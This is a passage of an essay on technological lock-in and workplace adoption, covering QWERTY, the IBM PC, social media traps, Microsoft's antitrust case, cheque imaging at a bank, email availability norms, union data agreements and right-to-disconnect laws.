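*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) is largely why the typewriter keyboard is the standard example of lock-in. In early typewriters, the metal bars that carried the letters swung up to the paper and jammed when their keys were struck in quick succession. The inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard until the bars jammed less often, and the arms maker Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873. Around 1880 there were only about 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Rival makers found ways to avoid the jamming altogether. Some sold a keyboard with the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of jam-free machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

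David's explanation is touch typing, which came in late in the 1880s. Its pioneers developed it on the Remington. Typists wanted to learn the keyboard most offices had, and offices wanted the machine most typists knew. An employer had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system".

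The evidence that QWERTY was the wrong choice came mostly from comparisons with the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and a colleague patented in the 1930s. In a US Navy experiment during the Second World War, retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard reportedly paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

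Their later article for a general audience, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), describes the Navy study. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak gained 75% in speed, and 18 who had extra training on QWERTY gained 28%. The Navy measured the Dvorak group from its first test to its last, but measured the QWERTY group from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies, owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard and, by one account, ran the experiment. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, a US government test in 1956 found QWERTY at least as efficient as Dvorak.

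Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, replies that three studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put Dvorak ahead, by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. An advantage of that size should be enough to win in an ordinary competitive market, so Kay infers that something kept Dvorak from winning. Kay also examined how the letter bars were arranged inside the 1873 machine and found that QWERTY was about as good a solution to jamming as its designers could have found with their resources, though jamming later stopped being a problem.

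The evidence for lock-in is much better than the evidence for large losses. A typist would have had to retrain and then find an employer with the right machine for a gain of perhaps 5%, so it made sense for nearly everyone to keep the layout they knew. But missing out on 5% is far from the disaster that made the story popular. Computers have since removed the need to find the right machine, because anyone can now change the layout in the settings for free. Hardly anyone does, which could be because relearning takes too much effort or because the gain is small. In a later reply to critics, David accepted that it is difficult to judge how much path dependence matters economically, because this means comparing whole alternative histories and not just their end points.

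Sholes and Remington chose a good keyboard layout for one machine, the typewriter, but no one ever chose a layout for the world's computers.

### The IBM PC

IBM released its Personal Computer in August 1981. To get it out quickly, the company bought most of the parts from other firms, including a processor from Intel and an operating system, DOS, from a small firm called Microsoft. It also published the technical details so that other firms would make software and add-on cards. As more people bought the machine, writing programs for it became more worthwhile, and the new programs attracted more buyers. Lotus 1-2-3, a much faster spreadsheet than VisiCalc, came out for the IBM PC in 1983 and gave offices a reason to buy one, as VisiCalc had done for the Apple.

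The IBM PC's success roughly fits Arthur's process, but it started from IBM's dominance in mainframes rather than from a small chance event. A data processing manager who had to approve a single machine could choose IBM's without much explanation. Many people bought it because they expected others to. An observer in 1981 could have predicted the winner better than the observer in Arthur's model can, although perhaps not how complete the win would be.

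IBM soon lost control of the standard it had created, and it failed when it later tried to change it. Microsoft had kept the right to sell its operating system to other manufacturers. The only important part IBM owned was the built-in code that starts the machine, and Compaq wrote its own version that did the same job without copying IBM's text. By the mid-1980s many firms were selling computers that ran IBM's programs. In 1987 IBM tried to take back the lead with a new internal design that competitors would have to license and that did not fit existing add-on cards. Nine rival manufacturers agreed on an extension of the old design instead, and buyers mostly ignored IBM's new one. In 2005 IBM sold its personal computer business to the Chinese firm Lenovo.

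In Reason, Liebowitz and Margolis object that computer users do switch. DOS replaced CP/M, an earlier operating system for small computers, and Windows replaced DOS. The first case is a fair counterexample, though CP/M had relatively few users, which made it easier to displace. The second is weaker because, as they note, switching to Apple's Macintosh meant throwing out a lot of DOS hardware, while switching to Windows did not. Windows also ran most DOS programs. Users were free to leave DOS as long as they could keep their old machines and programs, which is about what one would expect if they were locked in to those.

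### Products that their users would rather not have

People with the second-best keyboard are still glad to have a keyboard. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for a worse case, a product that many people use but wish did not exist. They ran an experiment on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students.

Students first said how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Then they answered the same question assuming that the researchers were also offering money to all the other participants at their university. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants' accounts deactivated, including their own. For the first question, the researchers would draw a price at random and pay a student to deactivate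 if the price was at least the amount the student had named, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. They also told students, truthfully, that the joint deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for people who used the platforms:

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
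|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leave while others are also offered money to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

If we take the TikTok averages at face value and count a campus without TikTok as zero, the typical user is at minus $24. A student who left alone would drop another $55, to minus $79. So each student is better off staying, even though all of them would be better off if none of them used TikTok. The standard way to measure a product's value uses only the first row, which makes TikTok look very popular.

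TikTok can do this because it affects people who don't use it. The more students use it, the more a student without an account misses. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, fear of missing out was the main reason for staying, named by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Students without an account wanted everyone to leave together even more than users did. Only 5% of people wanted to live without map apps, so the result is not just a general dislike of phones.

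These figures have limitations. The participants were students, and they put the chance that the joint Instagram deactivation would happen at about 45%. Deactivating accounts for a month on one campus is also different from abolishing a platform. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without it, although 60% placed a negative value on it in the experiment. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it and 46% placed a negative value on it. A large share of users are probably in a trap, but the evidence that most of them are is mixed.

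The second row of the table shows that users still wanted $39 or $37 to leave when they expected some of their peers to leave too, so a partial departure would probably not persuade the rest to follow. Australia has since tried something like a joint departure by law, banning under-16s from major social media platforms from December 2025. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues surveyed teenagers four months later for *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026) and found that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying the ban. The teenagers said they would want two out of three of their peers to obey before they did. Two months later, the share obeying had fallen to about 5%. This looks a lot like Arthur's model, in that the ban led some people to leave, but too few for the rest to follow.

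A similar pattern has turned up with generative AI. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues measured what about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager. Parents would pay much more if they believed that more of the other teenagers were using AI. The 2025 working-paper version, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, adds that information about possible harms did not reduce what parents would pay, but did make them more likely to want AI banned in schools. These parents were behaving consistently, because a ban would apply to everyone's children, while a parent who declined to buy would hold back only their own.

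### Competition and the spread of farming

The parents worried about relative position, which matters even for a product with no network effect. If a tool gives its users an edge, everyone else has a reason to adopt it, and once everyone has it the edge is gone. Allan Dafoe built a general theory, *military-economic adaptationism*, on this kind of pressure.

On this theory, competition eliminates societies whose choices make them weaker, or frightens them into copying stronger ones. The survivors become alike in whatever affects wealth and power, even if hardly anyone wanted this, but they can still differ in everything else. This happens only if the competition is strong enough, and lasts long enough, to harm those who choose differently.

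Farming is probably the best case for the theory. People took it up independently in several parts of the world, beginning about 11,500 years ago. Collins notes in *Warfare and the transition to agriculture* that early farmers were shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them and had worse nutrition and health, yet farming came to dominate. The skeletal evidence is hard to interpret, because an illness marks the bones only if the person survives for a while. But if farming did make life worse, it is hard to see why people chose it.

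Collins describes an answer by the economists Robert Rowthorn and Paul Seabright. Farmers have fields and stored food that others can steal, so they must invest in defence. But people who can defend a village can also attack one, so each community that took up farming became a threat to its neighbours, who then had a reason to farm and arm as well. The first village to farm could gain from it while the region ended up worse off, like the students on TikTok. Farming also feeds more people from the same land, so farmers tended to outnumber foragers in conflicts.

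Ancient DNA suggests that farming spread through Europe less because foragers took it up than because the descendants of people from what is now Turkey displaced or absorbed most of them. This happened slowly. Foragers near the Baltic lived within reach of farmers for more than a thousand years before farming took over there. Competition seems to have left very little choice, over several millennia, about whether most of Europe would farm, even though many people remained free to keep fishing throughout their own lives.

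### Computers and the productivity statistics

If competition spread computers through offices the way it spread farming, firms with computers should have pulled ahead of firms without them. For a long time nobody could see this in the figures. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". This puzzle became known as the productivity paradox. Output per hour in American business had grown by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973. From 1973 to 1995, while firms bought computers by the million, it grew by only about 1.5% a year.

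*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, uses the history of electric motors to explain why computers were slow to raise productivity. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not noticeably raise factory productivity in the United States until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, and the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. At first, owners simply replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor, because factories could then be light, single-storey buildings laid out in the order of the work. This required new buildings and managers who knew how to use them, and few owners would pull down a working factory to make the change. David expected computers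 to take a similarly long time to raise productivity, since offices had mostly used them to do the old paperwork faster.

The timing fits David's account quite well. Productivity growth rose to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, and economists generally credit computers with a good part of the rise. His account explains why the gains came late, but not why firms spent so much money before they arrived.

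Part of the answer is that businesses had less invested in computers than it seemed. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated in 1994 that computers made up only about 2% of the country's stock of business equipment and buildings, so even a very good return on them would barely have shown in national figures. Some firms may have been earning such a return. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 367 large firms from 1987 to 1991 and found that computers added far more to output, dollar for dollar, than other equipment did. An earlier study by Gary Loveman, with data from 1978 to 1984, had found that manufacturers would have done better to spend the money on almost anything else. Many individual buyers were not thinking about the firm's productivity. Managers who bought from below, like the one at the film studio, wanted to get their own work done sooner.

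Competition can also lead firms to make purchases whose benefits do not appear in the statistics. Suppose one of two banks in a town installs cash machines and takes customers from the other. The second bank then installs them too and wins its customers back. Each bank made a sensible purchase, but both now have the same business as before plus the cost of the machines. Their customers benefit from being able to get money at midnight, but the official figures for bank output hardly counted this, so a statistician would find no gain.

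In the 1980s it was hard to show that companies that bought computers were ahead of those that didn't. The strict form of Dafoe's mechanism, in which only adopters survive, therefore explains little about office computers before the mid-1990s. As with the first mainframes, fear of falling behind may have influenced executives more than any real penalty for waiting.

The mechanism fits American retail in the 1990s much better. Walmart combined very large stores and central warehouses with computers that tracked stock and shared data with suppliers. According to the consultancy McKinsey, Walmart had 9% of its market in 1987 and was about 40% more productive than its competitors. By the mid-1990s its share was 27% and its productivity advantage was 48%. Competitors then copied its methods, and their productivity rose by 28% between 1995 and 1999. Chains that could not keep up lost market share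 or closed. A retailer in 1998 who disliked electronic stock control had much less choice about it than an insurance company in 1958 had about a mainframe.

### People with a plan

All of these processes can happen without anyone intending the result, but in *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes an American case in which organised groups did intend it. Before the 1920s, city streets were for everybody, including pedestrians and children at play, and when a car hit someone, most people blamed the driver. Motor accidents killed more than 200,000 Americans during the 1920s, and in the cities most of the dead were pedestrians, many of them children. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people signed a 1923 petition for a law that would have required every car in the city to have a device limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour.

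Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned hard against the proposal, and the voters rejected it. Norton treats this as the moment when the car industry saw it might lose the streets and began to organise nationally. Its trade association offered newspapers a free service that turned their reports of local accidents into articles, which tended to blame the pedestrian. Motor clubs paid for safety lessons that taught children to stay out of the road. They also popularised the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country person who did not know how to behave in a city. Los Angeles adopted a traffic code in 1925 that restricted where people could cross. In 1928 a committee under the US Department of Commerce, on which the industry was well represented, published a similar model law for other cities.

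This is good evidence of control. The motor groups saw a real alternative in Cincinnati, rejected it, and got the rules they wanted. To know how much difference they made, we would need a similar country without such a campaign, and Britain is a partial comparison. Britain never made it an offence to cross an ordinary road away from a crossing, so American pedestrians probably lost a legal right because of the industry. But cars took over British streets too. The campaign seems to have determined who had to give way, and perhaps how soon, but it is much less clear that it determined whether city streets would fill with cars.

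The computer industry had organised interests of its own. By the 1990s Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of IBM-type personal computers. Lawyers had already taken up the economics of lock-in, and Reason reports that a brief against the government's 1990s settlement with Microsoft used the QWERTY story. In 1998 the US Department of Justice and a group of states brought a larger case against the company. In his findings of fact, the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, wrote that an "applications barrier to entry" protected Windows. People wanted the system with the most programs, and programmers wrote for the system with the most users, which is the kind of feedback Arthur described.

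Jackson also found that Microsoft had worked to keep the barrier up. Netscape's web browser threatened it, because programs that ran in a browser might one day run on any system. Microsoft forbade computer makers to remove its own browser from Windows. It made deals with internet providers to promote that browser over Netscape's, and it threatened to stop making Office for the Macintosh unless Apple did the same. IBM, which had given Microsoft the contract for DOS 14 years before Windows 95 came out, was still trying to sell a rival operating system. It paid more for Windows than its main competitors did, and it got its Windows 95 licence only 15 minutes before the launch event began.

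In 2001 an appeals court upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly, but overturned Jackson's order to split the company in two. The government had not argued that Microsoft acquired its monopoly illegally. Steering and lock-in can therefore both shape the same outcome. Network effects and IBM's mistakes gave Microsoft its position, and Microsoft then deliberately interfered with the choices of the next buyers, which Arthur's model assumes no one can do.

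Microsoft's control did not reach much further than the personal computer. The company had been selling software for mobile phones since before the iPhone came out in 2007. But programmers soon wrote for the iPhone and Google's Android because those phones had the users, and users stayed away from Microsoft's phones because they lacked programs. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion on it a year later.

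## Who decides how computers are used at work

By 1998, competition had left American retailers very little choice but to track their stock electronically. But each retailer still had to decide who would do what with the system, and whether stockroom jobs would become better or duller. These decisions usually matter more to employees than the purchase itself. There is good evidence that the same technology often allows different choices, but much less evidence that the people who do the work get to make them.

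### One machine on two floors

In 1994 one of the 20 largest banks in the United States introduced cheque imaging. A camera photographed each cheque as it went through a sorting machine, and software tried to read the amount. Until then a cheque could be in only one place at a time, and clerks spent much of the day looking for the right one. With imaging, any authorised employee could call up the picture on a computer. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) describe how two departments of this bank, which they call "Cabot Bank", used the system. They interviewed clerks and managers over 15 months, watched about ten hours of work in each department, and obtained the bank's figures on staffing and pay.

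The downstairs department handled ordinary deposits, 2.8 million cheques a day. Before imaging, the main job was proof machine operator. The operator took a bundle of cheques from a shop, pulled out the staples, typed in each amount, and compared the total with the deposit slip. If the two didn't match, the operator looked for the mistake.

The bank reorganised this work according to a standard plan from the company that sold the equipment. The plan divided up the operator's job. Preparers removed the staples and turned the cheques to face the same way. Software then read the amounts, and by 1999 it could do this for about 57% of cheques. Keyers typed in the rest, and image balancers looked for mistakes.

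| Job downstairs | Workers per million cheques | Hourly pay in 1998 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Proof machine operator, 1988 | 67 | $10.03 |
| Preparer, 1998 | 16 | $9.51 |
| Keyer, 1998 | 15 | $10 plus a bonus for speed and accuracy |
| Image balancer, 1998 | 22 | $11.00 |

In total, the department needed 53 workers per million cheques instead of 67. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), the economists' shorter account from the Boston Fed, reports that image balancers earned about 10% more than operators had and preparers about 5% less. Most operators managed the move to image balancing after 36 hours of classes and two weeks of support. The best keyers made $13.50 an hour with the bonus, which was easy to work out because the computer now recorded each keyer's speed. The bank laid nobody off, because it was buying other banks and the number of cheques was growing fast.

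The upstairs department dealt with exceptions, such as overdrafts, stopped cheques and doubtful signatures, and each clerk handled only one kind. A customer who was short of cash might write several cheques and then stop them, which could trigger an overdraft, a stop payment and a signature check at once. Three clerks then had to find the same cheque in a large box, and none saw the whole case. The customer sometimes paid two fees when only one was due. About 30% of the staff left every year.

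The bank could have added imaging to this arrangement just to save the clerks the search, but the vice-president in charge also wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". Managers asked groups of clerks what irritated them about their work, and the clerks largely agreed that one person should handle every exception on a given account. Management accepted the idea, gave each clerk 80 hours of training, and began the change before the imaging system was ready. By the end of 1995, the number of clerks needed for 65,000 exceptions a day had fallen from 650 to 530, and a year after imaging arrived it was 470.

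The reorganisation therefore accounted for 120 of the 180 positions saved, and imaging for the rest. This surprised the managers. When the economists asked why the bank hadn't reorganised in the 1980s, the managers said they had been busy absorbing other banks. The change may also have seemed worth the trouble only once imaging was on its way. In either case, someone who had only the figures for 1994 and 1996 would probably have credited the computers with the entire gain.

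Pay also rose. It averaged $13.50 an hour upstairs in 1998, compared with $10.64 in 1998 dollars for the more junior 80% of the staff in 1993. The two groups may not match exactly, but most clerks did move up a pay grade after the training. However, managers now looked for recruits with a record of solving problems. This favoured college graduates, so applicants with the same education as the clerks who stayed had a worse chance of being hired in 1998. Almost all of the 180 lost positions had belonged to people who had only finished high school.

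The vice-president did well on the four tests of control. Keeping the narrow jobs was an obvious alternative, the decision against it took effect, and the result was close to what the vice-president had wanted. The clerks had real influence over how the work was divided, but the vice-president had already decided that there should be fewer clerks.

Downstairs, the bank took the supplier's advice, and it is less clear that anyone weighed the alternatives. The two floors also did different work. Autor and colleagues suspect that the bank had kept the operator's tasks together mainly because passing paper between people was expensive. Once that cost fell, it made sense to specialise. Upstairs, knowing about a customer's stopped cheque helped a clerk deal with the same customer's overdraft. So the contrast between the floors doesn't by itself show that managers were free to choose. There is better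 evidence in the fact that some other banks introduced imaging and kept their exceptions clerks in narrow jobs, although the economists heard this only from a manager at Cabot.

Autor and colleagues also limit their claim about management's freedom with the phrase "at least in the short run". If one way of organising the work is clearly more efficient, competition might eventually force every bank to adopt it, as Dafoe's theory would predict. Autor and colleagues suspected that the broad jobs would prevail but thought it too early to tell. Competition may never have had time to produce a result, because in 2003 Congress passed a law that made it much easier for banks to exchange images instead of paper, and Americans have since written far fewer cheques.

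### Email

At Cabot Bank, somebody had to design the new jobs, so managers had a chance to consult the clerks. Email mostly spread without a similar chance for consultation.

In *When Technology Goes Awry*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes how IBM introduced internal email in the early 1980s. Computing power was expensive, so the team first measured how much employees already communicated by memo and telephone. It then bought a $10 million mainframe that should have handled that load easily. The machine was overloaded almost at once because people sent far more messages than before and copied them to many more colleagues. Newport writes that within days, employees had gone from occasional messages to constant communication.

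The evidence for this is thin. Newport relies on Adrian Stone, an engineer on the original team, who described the events about 30 years later, in a 2014 post on the question-and-answer website Quora and then in an interview. Newport's details also vary a little. In an interview with Fortune (2021), he included voicemail and handwritten notes among the messages that IBM counted. The overload itself is plausible, since people generally do more of something when it becomes quicker and easier, but one engineer's memory is weak support for the claim that a huge company's working habits changed within a week.

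Newport argues more generally that the tool "in some sense, made the decision". Nobody at IBM planned constant messaging or pushed for it, so Newport thinks determinism explains the case better than a search for the social group that wanted it. Newport concludes that engineers should measure and correct such side effects after release, as they would slow performance.

Better evidence comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, where the Harvard researcher Leslie Perlow spent several years studying why consultants were always reachable. The consultants assumed that someone had introduced this on purpose, but no one had. Perlow calls the process the "cycle of responsiveness". Newport, in *If You Don't Choose Your Work Habits, Your Habits Will Choose You*, illustrates it with an invented consultant called Alice:

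1. Alice has a client in a distant time zone and starts checking email late in the evening.
2. While online, Alice also answers a few messages from colleagues.
3. The colleagues notice and begin to expect answers before morning, so they send more messages at night, and more urgent ones.
4. Alice goes online more often to keep up and replies faster.
5. The colleagues now expect a reply within the hour, and the cycle continues from there.

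Suppose everyone at a firm tries to reply to messages in half the time colleagues expect, so as not to seem slow, and colleagues come to expect the new speed. After four rounds, the expected reply time falls from 12 hours to 45 minutes. Each step is a small courtesy or a sensible precaution, and no one ever decides that the whole firm should be on call at night.

One person can't easily change how computers are used at work. A consultant who stops answering messages at night looks less committed than colleagues who keep answering, and the firm promotes people partly on how committed they look. *Making Time Off Predictable* (Perlow and Porter, 2009) reports a survey of 1,000 consultants, bankers, lawyers and similar professionals. It found that 94% worked at least 50 hours a week, and most also spent another 20 to 25 hours monitoring their BlackBerrys (early smartphones with email) outside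 the office.

### Perlow's experiments

Perlow and Porter then tried to reverse the norm at BCG. They chose difficult projects so that nobody could attribute a success to an easy client.

In their first experiment, each member of a team of four had to take one full day off in the middle of every week, without checking email or voicemail. Everyone now worked 80% of the time, so BCG added a fifth consultant to give the client the same amount of work as before. In the second experiment, each member of another team took one scheduled night off a week, stopping work at 6 p.m. and reading no messages until morning. This team got no extra people, although it was restructuring a company after a merger and travelled constantly.

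Both teams resisted. The partner in charge of the first was nervous about telling the client, and one consultant doubted that the firm would promote someone who was getting a day off over someone who seemed to work harder. At first, some felt guilty whether or not they worked on their day off. The researchers held weekly meetings, which partners had to attend. At these meetings, the team reviewed the calendar, asked why anyone had missed time off, and discussed worries that members had submitted anonymously.

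The consultants took 90% of their days off and 98% of their nights off in the week they were due, though they moved some to another day for work reasons. Ten more teams then tried the night off. Over five months, their average agreement with the statement "I feel respected for setting boundaries" rose from 3.7 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale. They also rated job satisfaction, work-life balance, communication and the value they delivered to clients higher than other teams did, by about half a point on average. Every participant wanted to be on such a team again, and 76% of the rest of the office wanted to join one, which suggests that many people disliked a norm they were all keeping up.

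This is fairly good evidence that a group can reverse such a norm, but it has limits. The consultants rated themselves, and Perlow and Porter don't describe assigning teams at random. Besides time off, the teams got attention from senior partners, weekly discussions and a facilitator, so it is hard to tell which of these raised the ratings. The experiment also freed only one night a week, and the old norm still applied on the others. Still, the firm thought the results were worth the cost of full-time facilitators even in a recession, and according to Perlow's 2012 book, more than 900 of its teams eventually took part.

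The experiments also count against the stronger reading of Newport's argument. The consultants kept their phones and the same email system throughout. If the properties of email had dictated constant availability, an agreement to ignore email on Tuesdays should not have worked. Email made constant availability a very easy habit to fall into and a hard one for any person to break alone, which is closer to Winner's drift than to determinism.

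### Agreements between unions and employers

Perlow had the support of BCG's partners. In Scandinavia in the 1970s, trade unions tried to give employees a say that would not depend on the goodwill of management.

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to do its own research on computers with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist. According to Ehn's *Scandinavian Design*, the project began like an ordinary study, with researchers investigating planning systems for the union. People in the union could do little with the findings in their daily work, so the researchers had union members lead the work instead. Members at four workplaces formed groups, chose problems they knew from the shop floor, and asked the researchers for help. The groups met at least twice a week for two or three hours. One examined a production information system that the company was still developing,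 and another proposed a new arrangement for an assembly line.

The project's best-known result was a series of data agreements. A local agreement was reached at the beginning of 1974, and in April 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a central one. Management had to tell employees' representatives about computer systems before putting its decisions into effect, in language that non-specialists could understand. It also had to give the representatives access to the documentation. Workplaces could also elect a data shop steward, a union representative who specialised in such systems. According to teaching material from the University of Oslo (2022), a section of Norway's present Working Environment Act derives from this work.

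These are mostly rights to information. By the four tests, they help employees see the alternatives in time but don't let them choose one. A Swedish law that took effect in 1977 went a little further. It required employers to negotiate before any major change in production, but the employer decided if the two sides failed to agree. The prime minister, Olof Palme, called the law the greatest reform since universal suffrage. Ehn, who took part in several of the union projects, concedes that its practical effect was far less dramatic than Palme had suggested.

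Ehn's strongest example is a locomotive repair workshop in Örebro, Sweden. The state railway planned to install a system called ISA-KLAR, which would break each repair into tiny steps and print them in order: fetch these tools, go to the carriage, crawl into position, remove the pin. Union representatives sat on the project groups but found they could influence only details. In 1976 the union set up its own group of 14, with outside researchers, and concluded that ISA-KLAR had to stop until there was an agreement on how to design and use it. Management accepted this. Small groups that included repair workers then designed an alternative in which teams planned their own work and everyone learned the whole repair. A review about ten years later found that the union's ideas had lasted, but gave part of the credit to a new managing director who happened to hold similar views.

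In the 1980s, graphic workers' unions and researchers in the UTOPIA project designed a computer system for laying out newspaper pages, along with a more democratic way of organising the work around it. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet was the first to try the system. Kraft and Bansler (1992) report in *The Collective Resource Approach* that the newspaper bought the technology but rejected the new way of organising work, which the journalists' union also opposed.

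Kraft and Bansler reviewed this and other cases and conclude that the Scandinavian approach had no major effect on everyday practice. The Danish agreement, for instance, obliged employers only to announce a change and listen to the response. Local unions lacked time and expertise, and they usually became involved after management had made the important decisions. Researchers also found it hard to identify clear "decision points" at which a union could make a demand. National unions cut the funding when they saw that the projects threatened their good relations with employers. Kraft and Bansler rely on case studies and do not compare workplaces with and without such projects, so they may have missed modest effects. But supporters such as Ehn also say that the results fell short of their hopes.

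The rights have lasted. *Hovedavtalen LO Virke 2022-2025* (2023), an agreement between Norway's largest union federation, LO, and the employers' association Virke, still includes a framework agreement on computer-based systems. But employers often ignore such rights. The labour research institute Fafo (2023) surveyed 1,182 Norwegian workplaces about new technology and new ways of monitoring staff. The lawyers' union Juristforbundet has pointed out that nearly half of the employers said employee representatives had not taken part in introducing them, although representatives have a right to take part.

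In Britain, the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, called for "new technology agreements" in 1979. That June, the new Conservative government told Parliament that it would leave such agreements to employers and unions (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 June 1979 vol 969 c213W*, 1979). Maree (1984) describes a survey that had collected 225 agreements by 1982. Maree also describes a model agreement in which one large union asked for secure jobs, joint control over working conditions and protection from health hazards. But Markey, in *New Technology, the Economy and the Unions in Britain*, argues that most unions treated the agreements as productivity deals. They bargained over what members would get for accepting the machines, and largely left management to decide what the machines would do.

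Most British workers seem not to have objected much to computers. A 1985 Policy Studies Institute report on 1,200 factories found "little opposition from trade unions", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Technology accepted by British, says survey*. The main exception was the printers of the national newspapers, who had kept computer typesetting out for years. Their control ended in January 1986, when Rupert Murdoch's company moved its newspapers to a new plant at Wapping in east London and dismissed about 5,500 striking workers.

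German employees have a stronger right. Since 1972, an employer has needed the consent of the employees' elected works council before introducing equipment that monitors their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The courts have applied this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, which includes most office software. A works council at the hardware shop described at the beginning could have insisted, before the till arrived, on limiting what it recorded about each cashier's speed.

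Even this right depends on the employer introducing the technology. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled on a company that let its staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through their own private accounts. The works council, which represents the employees, wanted to stop this, but the court held that the council had no say because the employer could not see what the accounts recorded. The use of private accounts thus weakened the works council in much the same way that purchases made lower down in companies had once weakened the data processing department.

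### The right to disconnect

Several governments have passed laws to limit constant availability for work. Since 2017, French companies with at least 50 employees have had to negotiate over a "right to disconnect" from work messages or, if they can't reach an agreement, write their own policy. The law doesn't specify what the policy must achieve. Portugal went further in 2021 by banning employers from contacting staff outside working hours except in an emergency. Australian employers may still send such messages, but since August 2024, or August 2025 in small businesses, employees have been able to refuse to read or answer them unless the refusal is unreasonable.

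There is little good evidence on what these laws have changed. The most useful figures come from a 2023 study in which Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, surveyed employees in Belgium, France, Italy and Spain. Among employees of companies with a right-to-disconnect policy, 29% reported high job satisfaction, compared with 15% at companies without one. But firms that adopt such a policy may already have been better places to work, so the policy may explain only part of the gap, or none of it. Although all four countries had some form of the right in law, more than 80% of the employees surveyed received work messages outside their working hours in a typical week, and most of those replied.

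Perlow's cycle may explain such weak effects. An employee who uses a right to ignore messages still has to compete for promotion with colleagues who don't. At BCG the time off was compulsory and the whole team took it, so nobody could get ahead by giving it up.

Volkswagen adopted a compulsory rule of this kind in 2011, after negotiations with its works council. The company's servers stopped forwarding email to the work phones of some German staff half an hour after their shift ended and resumed half an hour before the next one began. These employees could not impress anyone by replying at ten in the evening, because the messages had not reached their phones. The agreement did not cover senior managers, who still received email at night.

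## How an optional tool becomes impossible to remove

Volkswagen could hold back email at night because little of its work depended on messages sent after hours. If the company had stopped the servers at ten in the morning, meetings, orders and repairs would have stalled, even though it had built cars for decades without email. An organisation can come to depend this heavily on a tool without anyone deciding that it should.

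### How dependence builds up

Library catalogues are a simple example because the old method was a physical object. Suppose a university library buys 10,000 books a year and lists them on cards in drawers.

1. The library puts a few computer terminals next to the drawers. Staff enter each new book in both catalogues, so the library could remove the terminals at almost no cost.
2. Doing everything twice seems wasteful, so staff stop making new cards. They start to order and label books from lists that the computer prints.
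3. The people who typed and filed the cards retire or move to other jobs, and the library sells the cabinets to make room for desks.
4. Readers search the catalogue from home, and other libraries use it to request loans. Booksellers send descriptions of new books in a format that only a computer can read.
5. The computer breaks down one morning, and staff can't tell a reader whether the library owns a book.

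During the first step, the library could have gone back to cards with no extra work. Ten years after it stopped making them, it would have to catch up on 100,000 books. If typing and filing the cards for one book takes ten minutes, that is nearly 17,000 hours of work, or about ten years for one person. Even then, readers could not search the cards from home. Suppliers eventually give up the old method too. The American library cooperative OCLC, which had sold catalogue cards since 1971, printed its last ones in 2015.

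Old methods don't always disappear. Edgerton (2008) points out that steam power was relatively more important in 1900 than in 1800, and that the world has more wooden furniture than ever. But the survival of card catalogues elsewhere doesn't help a library much if nobody on its staff knows how to keep one.

Some uses of a computer did not replace an older method. The European firms that Seabrook studied in 1984 were buying desktop computers that were optional at first but, Seabrook noted, might later become indispensable to a manager or the manager's staff. Most people began with familiar tasks, and new uses multiplied after about 18 months. A manager who used to work out one budget by hand might then compare 30 versions every week, and colleagues might start to plan around the comparisons. If the company took the computer away, the manager could still work out one budget by hand, but not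 30. This differs from lock-in to a particular product, because a company may easily switch spreadsheet programs and still be unable to do without spreadsheets.

### Weizenbaum's argument and Kelly's reply

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that a whole society can become dependent in this way. He had first-hand experience of the process, having designed the first computerised banking system (ben-Aaron, 1985, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*).

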